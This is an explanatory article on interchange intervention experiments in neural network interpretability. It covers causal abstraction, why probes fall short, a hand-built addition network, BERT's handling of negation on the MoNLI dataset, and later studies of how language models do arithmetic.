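# Early interchange intervention studies of natural language inference, arithmetic and equality networks

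## What was being tested, and how an interchange intervention works

An interchange intervention is an experiment on a trained neural network. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces one of its internal vectors with the vector the same network produced at the same place for a different input, and lets the computation finish. Between 2020 and 2022, a group based at Stanford University, around Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts, used these experiments to test whether networks that had learned a task reached their answers by a particular symbolic algorithm, a short series of explicit steps a person could write down.

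Anyone who knows an algorithm can work out how its final answer would change if one of its intermediate results were different. If a network follows that algorithm, some part of its internal activity should play the same role as that intermediate result, and swapping that part should change the network's answer in the same way.

### Why accuracy and probes leave the question open

Many procedures can produce the same correct answers. Potts (2021) illustrated this in a talk at Amazon, *Causal abstractions of neural networks*, with programs that label number words as even or odd. One program stores the correct answers for "four", "twenty one", "thirty two", "thirty six" and "sixty three" and answers "odd" for anything else, so it gets "twenty two" wrong. A better program looks up only the last word of the input, which is enough for "twenty two", "eighty nine" and "fifty six". It also answers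 "odd" for words missing from its table, so it gets "sixteen" wrong. Another program gets "sixteen" right, but an observer who sees only inputs and outputs still can't tell what its rule is.

Harder tests narrow down what a network's internal structure could be, but they don't establish what it is. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) tested networks on negated sentences whose key words had never appeared under negation in the extra training on negation. The networks passed, but the researchers called this weak evidence because no formal link connects success on such a task with any particular internal structure.

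So researchers had to look inside the network, and they usually did this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from the network's internal vectors. If a simple probe can recover the algorithm's intermediate result from a vector, the vector contains that information in some form, but the rest of the network may not use it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a hand-built network that takes in three numbers. One of its internal values is exactly the sum of the first two, so a probe can read that sum without error, yet the network gives the value a weight of zero when it computes its output.

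A probe is also a trained model, so it may learn to compute the property itself instead of finding it in the vector. Researchers partly addressed this by training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its score from the original probe's score. The difference, called selectivity, helps to catch probes that merely memorise. It doesn't show whether the network uses the property, because a probe can correctly find information that plays no causal role, such as the sum in the hand-built network.

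### Natural language inference and BERT

Two of the group's main studies concerned natural language inference (NLI). The task is to decide whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). "This is a pug" entails "This is a dog", but the reverse is neutral, since the dog could be a terrier. NLI suits the question because logicians have written down many of its rules, which gives researchers a known algorithm to look for. For example, negation reverses entailment, so "This is not a dog" entails "This is not a pug".

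The main network was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Google first trained it to fill in hidden words and judge whether one sentence follows another, and the Stanford group then trained it further on NLI examples. BERT splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words). A classification token, CLS, comes first, and separator tokens mark the ends of the premise and the hypothesis. The version in these studies has 12 layers. Each layer computes one vector for every token from all the vectors in the layer below, so a run of BERT produces a grid of vectors with 12 rows and one column per token. A final linear step turns the CLS token's vector in the top layer into a score for each label.

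Because the label is read from the CLS vector, no other vector in the top layer can affect it, which is why Geiger and colleagues left that layer out of their search in 2021. In the 2020 study, they probed 36 places in the grid for the entailment relation between two words, and the probes did well at 34 of them. Those 34 include the top-layer vectors above the two words themselves, which can't affect the label. So probes can find information in vectors that the network doesn't use for its answer, even in an ordinary trained network and not just in one built to demonstrate this.

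### Setting a variable and replacing a vector

To compare an algorithm with a network, the group rewrote the algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. The algorithm in this form is called the high-level model. The group credited the idea of treating programs as causal models to earlier work by Thomas Icard, who became a co-author in 2021. Intervening on a causal model means setting a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual rule, and letting all the other rules run as before.

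An algorithm can decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis when the two sentences differ in one word. It stores in a variable whether the premise's word is narrower or broader than the hypothesis's word. If the sentences contain "not", it returns the reverse of the stored relation. Otherwise, it returns the relation itself. A result of "narrower" means entailment, and "broader" means neutral. For the premise "This is not a tree" and the hypothesis "This is not an elm", the variable holds "broader", the negation reverses it to "narrower", and the answer is entailment. If we set the variable to "narrower" without changing the sentences, the negation reverses it to "broader", and the answer becomes neutral.

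The replacement value comes from a second input, called the source. The input that the model is processing is called the base. For example, the pair "This is a pug" and "This is a dog" can be the source when the replacement value is "narrower", because that pair gives the variable that value.

A location is a part of the network whose activity the experimenter can replace, such as the vector above one token at one layer. An alignment is a proposed pairing of each variable in the high-level model with a location. Suppose the alignment pairs the word relation with the vector above the hypothesis's key word at layer three. The interchange intervention then has four steps.

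1. Run BERT on the source (pug and dog) and save the vector at the location.
2. Run BERT on the base (the negated tree and elm) as far as layer three.
3. Overwrite the vector above "elm" with the saved vector from above "dog".
4. Let the remaining layers compute from the altered grid, and read the label.

If that vector carries the word relation and the later layers rely on it, the label should switch from entailment to neutral, as it did in the high-level model. If the label stays the same, information that matters for the answer must be somewhere else. Geiger and colleagues illustrated the method with these same word pairs in 2020. The test is fairly demanding because the swap moves the whole vector, including any information besides the relation, presumably such as the fact that the source word was "dog", and none of that other information may affect the answer.

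### The general test

One swap that comes out right proves little. Write *C* for the high-level model and *V* for one of its variables, *N* for the network and *L* for the location aligned with *V*, *b* for the base and *s* for the source. The hypothesis is that

*C*[*V* ← *s*](*b*) = *N*[*L* ← *s*](*b*)  for every base *b* and every source *s*.

The left side is the high-level model's answer on the base input when *V* is set to the value it takes on the source input. The right side is the network's answer on the base input when *L* is set to the vector it takes on the source input. The test compares only these final answers, so it doesn't require interpreting the vector.

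A base and source that satisfy the equation form a successful pair. The pairs are ordered, because putting the "dog" vector into the elm sentence is a different experiment from putting the "elm" vector into the dog sentence. A sample of 1,000 examples therefore gives a million pairs, counting each example paired with itself.

Some successes are not evidence on their own. When the variable has the same value on the source and the base, the intervention doesn't change the high-level model's answer. A network that ignores the location won't change its answer either, so it passes if it was right on the base. The group therefore singled out impactful pairs, those for which the intervention changes the high-level model's output. To pass on such a pair, the network must change its answer too, which it can't do if it doesn't use the location.

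Geiger and colleagues did not expect a trained network to satisfy the equation for every pair, so they looked for subsets of examples on which it always holds. They treated each example as a point and joined two points with a line if the examples formed a successful pair in both orders. A clique is a set of points in which every two are joined. Because the equation holds for every pair in a clique, they could say that the high-level model describes the network exactly on those examples. They counted only cliques with at least one impactful pair. Searching for large cliques and determining how large a clique chance alone would produce are separate problems.

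A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the network may follow another algorithm, or it may follow this one but store the value at another location. The early studies dealt with this by trying candidate locations one after another. Distributed alignment search, a later method from 2023, instead learns the relevant directions in activation space by gradient descent.

In 2020 Geiger and colleagues admitted that their method had no formal grounding yet. The 2021 paper grounded it in constructive abstraction, a relation between two causal models that the philosopher Sander Beckers and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern had defined. One assigns each high-level variable its own group of network units, with no overlap between groups; some units may be left over. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network if every allowed intervention on the groups corresponds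 to an intervention on the variables, and the two computations then match. Geiger and colleagues proved that complete success, where the equation holds for all pairs, makes a high-level model with the one intermediate variable *V* a constructive abstraction of the network.

The relation can hold even when the network has many more connections than the high-level model. Every vector in BERT's grid depends on every vector in the layer below, while the high-level model may have only a few arrows. A location may even correlate with parts of the input that its variable ignores, provided that this extra information has no effect on the answer. The word "allowed" also limits the claim, because in the proof for the NLI networks the location may take only vectors that the network produces on some example in the dataset. The proof therefore does not cover arbitrary vectors or other kinds of sentences.

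### Forerunners

Researchers were checking networks against the variables of an algorithm before interchange interventions were introduced. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks*, trained small recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, on bracketed sums such as (5 − (2 + 3)). They considered two strategies for solving these sums. A recursive strategy finishes each bracket before combining it with the rest and has to store the partial results, whereas a cumulative strategy keeps a running total and tracks whether the next number counts as plus or minus. They then trained probes to predict the number each strategy would be storing at each step. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the probes' predictions correlated with the cumulative strategy's values at 0.95 and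 with the recursive strategy's at 0.52. From the probe evidence alone, they concluded that their best network roughly followed the cumulative strategy, although the fit was poor for expressions whose brackets nest to the right.

Other researchers had begun to alter internal states. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how a recurrent language model chooses between verb forms such as "suggests" and "suggest" when other nouns stand between subject and verb. They stopped the model just after the subject, had probes predict singular or plural, and adjusted the activations to move the probes' output towards the correct number. The model then chose the right verb form in 85.4 per cent of sentences, up from 78.1 per cent. This result supports the use of probes, since the information they had found evidently mattered to the model, but it took an intervention to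 show this. The new activations were computed from a probe's error signal rather than taken from a run on another sentence.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, came closest to the later method. They gave the language model GPT-2 a prompt such as "The nurse said that" and measured the ratio between the probabilities of "he" and "she". Then they set selected neurons to the values they take when "man" replaces "nurse", leaving the prompt unchanged, and measured how far the ratio shifted. Mechanically, this is already an interchange intervention, with the nurse sentence as base and the man sentence as source. In a related experiment on pronouns, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) in the small GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all of them. They also noted an advantage over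 clinical trials, where nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, since a researcher can run the same input through a network under any intervention. The Stanford group added the algorithm, which gives a definite answer that the network should produce for each base and source. Vig and colleagues had instead measured how much of an effect passes through a component.

### The studies in order

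- November 2020: Geiger and colleagues publish the study of entailment and negation in BERT, which introduces the interchange intervention.
- 2020: separate work from the group examines, through behaviour, whether networks can learn to judge equality.
- 2021: Geiger and colleagues present the three-number addition example, the formal theory, and experiments on sentences with several quantifiers ("every", "some", "no", "not every").
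- December 2021, as a preprint, and 2022 in published form: the group turns the test into a training method, which pushes a network to take on a chosen causal structure while it learns.

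## A network that adds three numbers

Geiger and colleagues explained their 2021 method with an example from arithmetic. A network takes in three whole numbers from 0 to 9, called *x*, *y* and *z*, and outputs their sum. A person might add *x* and *y* first and then add *z*. As a causal model, that algorithm has two intermediate variables. *S1* holds *x* + *y*, *W* holds a copy of *z*, and the output is *S1* + *W*. The hypothesis is that one location in the network plays the role of *S1* and another plays the role of *W*.

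If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), the algorithm normally returns 6 on the base and 15 on the source. If we set *S1* to its source value, 9, and leave *z* at 3, the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12. If we instead set *W* to its source value, 6, it returns 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. A network that follows the algorithm should therefore return 12 when we swap in the source's vector at the location for *S1*, and 9 when we do so at the location for *W*. Since 12 is not the correct answer to either input, a network is unlikely to return it by accident. If the swapped vector has no effect, the network returns 6, and if the vector carries the source's whole answer, the network returns 15.

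This example is hypothetical, since Geiger and colleagues did not train an adding network or measure anything on one. They assumed that they knew the locations of *S1* and *W* and that every swap succeeds, to show what complete success would prove. The only weights they gave for such a network are the ones they set by hand in the probe example described earlier.

### Two networks with the same hidden units

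That hand-built network has three hidden units:

- *h1* = *x* + *y*
- *h2* = *x* + *y* + *z*
- *h3* = *z*

The network's output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so it returns only *h2*, the hidden unit that already holds the total.

A variant of this network has the same hidden units but output weights of 1, 0 and 1. It returns *h1* + *h3*, so it does add *z* to a stored *x* + *y*. Both networks give the correct sum for every input. A probe on *h1* recovers *x* + *y* perfectly in both, and no probe on the hidden layer can distinguish the two networks, because they differ only in their output weights.

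Swaps do tell them apart. With the same base and source as before, the outputs are:

| Unit taken from the source | Paper's network | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| *h1* (*x* + *y*) | 6 | 12 |
| *h2* (the total) | 15 | 6 |
| *h3* (*z*) | 6 | 9 |

The variant returns 12 and 9, as the algorithm requires. In the paper's network, replacing *h1* doesn't change the output. Replacing *h2* changes it to 15, which shows that *h2* stores the total of the source's *x*, *y* and *z*. Swapping any set of units that includes *h2* also gives 15, and swapping any other set gives 6, so nothing in the hidden layer of the paper's network can serve as *S1*.

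There are also networks in between. If all three output weights are one half, the output is still exactly *x* + *y* + *z*, but swapping *h1* now gives 9. The unit clearly matters, yet the test counts this as a failure, just as it does for a unit with no effect. (Later researchers have tried combining several algorithms to describe one network.)

As in BERT, probes can read values that the models don't use in newer language models. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, for the capital of the country that a given city is in. The model never writes the country's name. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could read the country with 92 to 100 per cent accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but replacing the whole vector there did not change the answer. At an earlier token, replacing only the part of the vector that carries the country changed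 the answer in 79 percentage points more pairs than replacing a random part did.

Probes can also miss information that a network contains. Merin made sets of prompts that differed in a single digit and showed that information about this digit reaches the last token in four language models. An ordinary probe, given one prompt at a time and tested on new kinds of question, never read the digit with more than 52 per cent accuracy, even after training on 45,000 questions. A probe's failure is therefore only weak evidence that a value is missing.

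### Counting all the pairs

Ten choices for each of three numbers give 1,000 possible inputs and 1,000,000 ordered pairs of base and source. When we swap *h1*, the variant passes the test for every pair.

A location that does nothing passes on some of them too, namely those where the source has the same *x* + *y* as the base. There is one way to get a sum of 0 from two digits, two ways to get 1, and so on up to ten ways to get 9, then back down to one way to get 18. The number of matching combinations is therefore

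1² + 2² + … + 9² + 10² + 9² + … + 2² + 1² = 670

out of 100 × 100 = 10,000, or 6.7 per cent. Since *z* can be anything, that makes 67,000 of the million pairs. None of them is impactful, so the idle location scores zero on the 933,000 pairs that are.

Swapping the total unit, *h2*, in the paper's network gives the source's full total, which matches the prediction for *S1* whenever base and source have the same *z*. That happens in 100,000 pairs, of which 93,300 are impactful. With (1, 2, 3) as base and (4, 5, 3) as source, for example, the network returns 12, as it would if it had stored *x* + *y* separately.

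Even a success on an impactful pair doesn't show that the location holds the value we had in mind, so the source should also differ from the base in the parts of the input that the variable is supposed to ignore. If we tested only the 100 inputs with *z* = 3, the total unit would pass every time and the inputs would form a clique. In a sense that result is correct, because when *z* never changes, *x* + *y* + 3 carries the same information as *x* + *y*. But we wouldn't learn what the network does when *z* varies.

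### Numbers that nobody has added yet

Even a perfect score over all million pairs doesn't show that the network has computed *x* + *y* at the location chosen for *S1*. Suppose we choose the input embeddings for *x* and *y*, taken together, as that location. (An embedding is the vector that represents an input when it enters the network.) The network hasn't added anything at that point. Yet if we replace the embeddings of 1 and 2 with those of 4 and 5, the network adds 4, 5 and 3 and returns 12, as it should. The output is correct for every base and source, in both hand-built networks and in any other network that adds correctly.

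Excluding the input embeddings from *S1*, on the grounds that the formal definition already assigns them to the algorithm's input variables, doesn't solve the problem. Consider a network whose hidden layer copies *x*, *y* and *z* unchanged and whose output step adds all three. This network never computes *x* + *y* on its own. But the copies of *x* and *y* are separate from the inputs, so they are available for *S1*, and swapping them together passes on all million pairs.

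A perfect score shows that *x* and *y* affect the output only through that location, and that the location's causal effect on the output depends only on their sum. It doesn't show that the network has computed the sum there. Geiger and colleagues went further in interpreting their example, concluding that at this location *x* and *y* "are composed to form a neural representation with content x+y". That conclusion needs evidence beyond the swaps. The same ambiguity comes up with networks that judge equality.

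In a hand-built network, we can test whether the location holds separate copies of the numbers or only their sum by swapping a smaller part of it. If it holds separate copies, we can replace the copy of *x* alone and get 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it holds only the sum, no part of it corresponds to *x* alone. In a trained network with thousands of dimensions, we would first have to find the part that carries *x*. Comparing vectors doesn't settle the question either. A location that stored only the sum would have the same vector for 1 + 2 as for 3 + 0, but a trained network could compute the sum and also keep traces of the original numbers, which would make the vectors differ.

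Merin designed several checks for this problem. One compares a probe for the sum with a probe that gets only the separate numbers. Another tests whether the supposed sum becomes a difference when the question has a minus sign instead of a plus. A third swaps only the directions that carry the candidate value, after removing any that carry copies of the inputs.

The last precaution makes a large difference. In problems with two equations, where the result of one is used in the other, a swap that left the copies in place changed the answer in 28 to 35 per cent of pairs. Without the copies, the figure was 1 to 3 per cent. A researcher who used the looser swap could easily have reported a stored intermediate result when most of the effect came from the original numbers. The stricter swap can miss intermediate values, though. Merin also tried it on five small transformers known to use one, and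 found it in only three.

### How language models add

Since 2021, researchers have studied how language models trained on ordinary text add numbers. The studies so far give little support to the idea that these models store an intermediate sum and then add the next number to it. But most of the studies don't test this directly, because they use only two numbers, so *x* + *y* is already the answer.

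Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find the components that matter, they replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on another prompt. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where the feed-forward layers (the parts of the network that process each token's vector separately) produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer were enough to do the arithmetic. Most of these neurons follow a narrow rule. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Many such neurons each add a little to the correct answer's score, so it ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of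 heuristics" and concluded that the models follow neither a single algorithm nor a memorised table.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in three models of similar size, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. In their account, a model represents a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 sit at the same point, so that circle gives the last digit. The combined shape is a kind of helix, and adding two numbers amounts to turning the circles, like the hand of a clock. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, the process has four steps:

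1. The model represents each number as a helix above its own token.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both helices to the last token.
3. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum.
4. Layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer.

The researchers tested the first step with swaps. Copying the full vector of a number into a prompt with a different number raised the score of the matching answer by 8.34 on average. Copying only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, so the helix contains most of the information the model uses. They could not isolate the calculation in step 3 that turns two helices into one, and acknowledged that this clock method may be only one of several that a model uses in parallel.

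The two accounts disagree about how orderly the calculation is, but both place it at the last token, in the middle and later layers. The helix for the sum is also fairly good evidence that a language model can hold a sum in a vector and use it later. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) gives supporting evidence from probes, which could read the sum of two numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from about layers 16 to 18, and its individual digits in deeper layers.

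A model may also break the problem up differently. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), researchers looked for neurons that add digit by digit, in the layers after the numbers reach the position where the model forms its answer. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) covers sums of several numbers and treats each column separately. For 17 + 25 + 36, the units add up to 18, so the model writes 8 and carries 1, and the tens add up to 6, or 7 with the carry. This method never produces 42, the sum of the first two numbers. A network that worked this way would fail the test for *S1* even though it stored intermediate results, because those results would come from a different algorithm.

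The experiment closest to the 2021 example is in *All for One* (2025), by Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues. They gave sums of the form A + B + C to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. If the model kept a running total, it would most naturally store A + B in the vector above the token B. To test this, they replaced each token's vector in the first 15 of the model's 32 layers with an average over many other sums that had the same token in that place. The vector above B could then still reflect B and that the prompt was a sum, but nothing about A. For the next two layers, they let only the last token read from the others. In the remaining layers, the last token had to finish the calculation without reading from the other tokens.

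The restricted model still solved 99.5 per cent of the sums that the full model got right, so Llama 3 doesn't need to store A + B at B's token position. It could still add A and B at the last token and then add C, which this experiment can't detect. The full model might also compute A + B early without needing to. The result holds only for plain arithmetic prompts. Under the same restrictions, the model got almost no correct answers on simple word problems and Python programs with two numbers.

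Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) report contrary evidence in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model expressions that mix two kinds of operation, such as 2 + 3 × 3. They then applied the model's final output step to the vectors in earlier layers to see which token ranked highest at each one. For 2,799 (63.6 per cent) of the 4,401 expressions that the model solved, the intermediate result (9 in this example) was the top-ranked token at some layer.

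This suggests that the model often works out the inner step, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on that step, because Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues didn't replace the intermediate result with another value to see whether the answer changed to match. In an expression such as 2 + 1 × 3, the intermediate result, 3, is also one of the numbers in the question, so finding it inside the model need not mean that the model calculated anything.

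In one experiment, Merin swapped intermediate results in Ouro, a model with 1.4 billion parameters that runs the same layers up to four times, on problems with three numbers. Merin found no sign of a running total before Ouro had read the third number. Just before the last digit of the answer, Merin found a faint trace of the result for the first two numbers, but could not distinguish it from the final answer with the third number added back. The paper's hand-built network has the same property, since subtracting *h3* from *h2* gives *x* + *y*, although the network never uses that value. Replacing the trace in Ouro changed the answer's last digit in 4 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.3 per cent for a random replacement.

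The other experiment used the linked equations, and the model answered without writing intermediate steps. Merin replaced the complete vectors at all five positions between the equation for the intermediate result and the token before the answer, at every layer. If the model carried the intermediate result forward through those positions, its answer should have changed to match the new value. The answer changed this way in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of pairs, while the same kind of swap at the token of one of the original numbers worked in 88 to 90 per cent. A probe had read the intermediate result at the last token of the prompt with up to 58 per cent accuracy. The swap produced the other problem's answer in 8 per cent of pairs with different final answers, mostly through the equals sign just before the answer, so the model may begin to form its answer slightly early.

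## BERT on word-level entailment and negation

In 2020 the Stanford group first tried interchange interventions on a trained network, a BERT model that judged pairs of sentences differing in one word. For example, dancing is a kind of moving, so "dance" entails "move". Negation reverses this, so "not move" entails "not dance", but someone who isn't dancing may still be moving. Logicians call a context downward monotone if a true sentence stays true when a narrower word replaces a broader one, as with "not". In an upward monotone context, such as a plain sentence without negation, a true sentence stays true when a broader word replaces a narrower one.

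### The MoNLI dataset

Geiger and colleagues built a dataset called Monotonicity NLI, or MoNLI, around this regularity. They drew sentences at random from SNLI, a large general-purpose collection of NLI examples, and chose a noun in each. Then they searched WordNet, a database of English word meanings, for broader and narrower words to replace it. They kept a replacement only if it occurred in SNLI's training data and produced a grammatical, coherent sentence.

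Each replacement produced two examples, one in each direction. For instance, "plants" was replaced with "flowers" in "The three children are not holding plants". The original sentence entails the new one, but the label from the new sentence to the original is neutral. Without "not", the two labels would be reversed.

MoNLI has 2,678 examples. In 1,202 of them the replaced word is in the scope of "not", and in the other 1,476 nothing reverses the entailment. Half of the labels are entailment and half are neutral, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. The words and sentences come from SNLI, so a model trained on SNLI can't fail because of unfamiliar vocabulary.

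### Accuracy with and without "not"

Geiger and colleagues trained four models, CBOW, BiLSTM, ESIM and BERT, on SNLI and tested them on MoNLI. CBOW, the simplest, adds up each sentence's word vectors and ignores word order. BiLSTM reads each sentence in both directions, and ESIM also matches words across the two sentences. The researchers then trained each model further on some of the negated examples and tested it on the rest.

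| Model | Unnegated MoNLI | Negated MoNLI | Held-out negated examples after further training | SNLI before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 64.6% | 22.9% | 95.5% | 78.9%, 65.9% |
| BiLSTM | 73.2% | 37.9% | 93.5% | 81.6%, 74.6% |
| ESIM | 86.6% | 39.4% | 96.2% | 87.9%, 56.9% |
| BERT | 94.4% | 2.2% | 90.0% | 90.8%, 90.5% |

BERT's 2.2 per cent is far worse than guessing. It labelled the negated pairs almost exactly as if "not" were absent, so its answers reflected how the words were related but did not reverse the relation. Only 38 SNLI examples have a negation in both sentences, which is one possible explanation. But the scores hardly changed when Geiger and colleagues added MNLI, another general collection, which has about 18,000 such examples. They suspected that few of those examples require this kind of reasoning.

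For the further training, Geiger and colleagues split the negated examples by word, so that no replaced word in the test examples had appeared in the training examples. With a random split, a model could memorise that "plants" and "flowers" under "not" means entailment, and then be tested on the same two words in another sentence. Splitting by word means the model has to reverse the relation between two words it has never seen negated in MoNLI. The test was narrow, though, because they list one word for each example, and the 200 held-out examples fall under only six words, with "dog" and "building" accounting for 152 of them.

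BERT was the only model that passed this test without losing much accuracy on SNLI. Its knowledge of word relations seems to come from its original training on raw text. Without training on SNLI, BERT still scored 96.7 per cent on the held-out examples, whereas a version that started from random weights scored 62.3 per cent. Even 62.3 per cent is above chance, so the dataset probably contains some unintended clues.

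Models may also need less information about sentence structure to pass the test than it appears. CBOW, which ignores word order, scored 95.5 per cent. And because every test example is negated, a model could pass by always reversing the word relation, whether or not "not" is present. BERT's SNLI score makes that unlikely, but SNLI contains few pairs like MoNLI's, and the accuracy table doesn't include results on unnegated MoNLI examples after the further training.

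### INFER and its one variable

Geiger and colleagues wanted to know whether the retrained BERT follows the algorithm behind MoNLI. This is the algorithm from the earlier tree and elm example. They called it INFER, and it has four lines:

1. Set *lexrel* to the relation between the two differing words.
2. If the sentences contain "not",
3. return the reverse of *lexrel*.
4. Otherwise, return *lexrel*.

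The only variable is *lexrel*, short for "lexical relation", which holds either "narrower" or "broader".

The probes covered 36 locations, which were the vectors above the CLS token, the premise's word and the hypothesis's word in each of BERT's 12 layers. Probes for *lexrel* failed at only two of these, above CLS in layers 1 and 2. Probes for INFER's final answer also failed above CLS in layers 3 and 4. This pattern would fit BERT gathering the word relation above CLS in layers 3 and 4 and applying the negation afterwards.

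It would also fit other accounts, partly because one word in a MoNLI example is often enough to predict the relation. If the hypothesis's word is "elm", the premise's word is almost certainly broader. A probe that detects "elm" can therefore output "broader" even if BERT does not compare the two words. Geiger and colleagues trained and evaluated the probes on the whole of MoNLI, so the probes could easily have learned such associations.

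### Seven million swaps

In the earlier swap example, the vector above "dog" from the pug and dog sentences replaces the vector above "elm" in the negated tree and elm sentences. BERT passes if its answer changes from entailment to neutral, as INFER's does.

After a partial trial of all 36 locations, Geiger and colleagues ran the full experiment at one of them, the vector above the hypothesis's word in layer 3. They swapped this vector between every two examples in both directions, for a total of about 7 million swaps (2,678 × 2,678).

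A simple search through the results found four non-overlapping cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If swaps had made BERT answer at random, a clique of more than 20 examples would have been extremely unlikely. Within each clique, every swap produced the answer INFER predicts, and many swaps changed BERT's answer. Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT "at least partially embeds a theory of lexical entailment and negation".

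The result is partial, since the cliques together contain only 245 examples, about 9 per cent of MoNLI. The largest one found covers only 13 of the dataset's 69 hyponyms (narrower words), which Geiger and colleagues took as a sign that it forms a coherent region of meaning rather than a random sample. They also noted that the true extent might be larger, because BERT could store the relation in different places for different inputs, or in only part of a vector, and because their search did not guarantee finding the largest clique.

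### A relation or just a word?

The tested location is directly above the hypothesis's word, so the vector there could encode only that word's identity. Later layers would then compare it with the premise's word, which is available at other locations. If so, a swap makes BERT compare the base's premise word with the source's hypothesis word, and the vector at the tested location never encodes a relation between the words.

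The pug and dog example can't tell the two readings apart. After the swap, a BERT of the word-only kind would compare "This is not a tree" with "This is not a dog". Neither sentence entails the other, so the answer is neutral, which is also INFER's prediction. (Geiger and colleagues treated the task as having two answers, so anything short of entailment counts as neutral.)

Without "not" in the base, the predictions differ. The base is now "This is a tree" and "This is an elm", which is neutral before the swap. INFER receives "narrower" from the source and returns entailment. The word-only reading compares "This is a tree" with "This is a dog" and still predicts neutral. The same reasoning applies to other swaps between trees and dogs:

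| Base | Source | INFER | Word-only reading | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tree → elm | pug → dog | entailment | neutral | yes |
| elm → tree | dog → pug | neutral | neutral | no |
| elm → tree | pug → dog | entailment | neutral | yes |
| not tree → not elm | pug → dog | neutral | neutral | no |
| not elm → not tree | dog → pug | entailment | neutral | yes |

When the words are unrelated, the word-only reading always predicts neutral, so the two readings differ exactly when INFER predicts entailment. In the third row, INFER's answer is entailment both before and after the swap, so the pair is not impactful. It is still useful, because swapping in a vector that held only a word would change that answer.

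Swaps among related words are less informative. Take four unnegated examples: elm → tree, pine → tree, tree → oak and tree → birch. For every swap among them, the word-only reading makes the same prediction as INFER. For instance, if we move "tree" from the first example into the third, BERT compares "tree" with "tree" and outputs entailment, as INFER also predicts. These four examples would form a clique containing impactful pairs even if the vector held only a word.

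A clique with more varied words would be harder to explain with the word-only reading. Suppose that a clique contains both values of *lexrel* and that its words come from at least three families, such as trees, dogs and instruments, with no entailments between families. The word-only reading fails for an unnegated base with a "narrower" source from another family, and for a negated base with a "broader" source from another family. Such a clique must contain at least one of these pairs. So the clique of 98 examples may well be evidence against the word-only reading, depending on how closely its words are related. Geiger and colleagues did not report how often BERT succeeded on the swaps that distinguish the two readings.

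Even those swaps can't rule out that the vector above the hypothesis's word contains the identities of both words rather than their relation, since BERT has had several chances to copy information between tokens by layer 3. If it does, a swap would bring over the source's whole word pair, and the later layers could work out the relation from it. INFER's prediction would then be right every time, as it is in the adding network when separate copies of *x* and *y* are swapped together. Later work by the same group makes this a serious possibility. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examined another fine-tuned BERT at a different location and found that an apparent representation of the relation split almost perfectly into two word identities.

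*Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021), by Julia Rozanova and colleagues, had already cited the original swaps as evidence that NLI models represent the relations between concepts quite well and use them to predict entailment. That conclusion is stronger than the swaps justify. They support the claim that, on some examples, the vector affects the answer in a way that fits the relation, but not that the vector represents the relation itself.

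### When "not" doesn't reverse the answer

INFER's second line checks only whether the sentences contain "not". This is enough in MoNLI because any "not" applies to the replaced word. In ordinary English, "not" may apply to something else, and two negations can cancel out.

*ScoNe* (She et al., 2023), a project that included Bowman, Geiger and Potts, tested these cases using six versions of each of the 1,202 negated MoNLI examples. In one set, the premise mentions a cowboy falling off a horse, and the hypothesis replaces "horse" with "racehorse". The researchers trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on general NLI collections and on MoNLI before testing it. They tested InstructGPT, OpenAI's language model of the time, without further training. The table gives each model's accuracy, and InstructGPT's figures are for the best prompt they found.

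| Negations | Example | Is INFER right? | DeBERTa | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fell off a horse | yes | 96.2% | 99% |
| One, applying elsewhere | did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse | no | 87.5% | 97% |
| Two, both applying elsewhere | was not very old, was not proud that he fell | no | 99.5% | 98% |
| One, applying to the word | did not fall off a horse | yes | 100% | 69% |
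| One applying, one elsewhere | did not fall, but the competition was not too important | yes | 100% | 43% |
| Two, both applying | no way that the cowboy did not fall | no | 8.9% | 89% |

DeBERTa did well on two of the three kinds of sentence for which INFER always gives the wrong answer, so it wasn't simply checking for "not". Its rule seems closer to "reverse the relation if any negation applies to the word", which fails only when two negations cancel. On MoNLI alone, that rule and INFER give identical answers. Even if every swap on MoNLI succeeded, we therefore couldn't tell which of the two a network follows, just as we can't learn the role of *z* from the adding test if *z* never changes.

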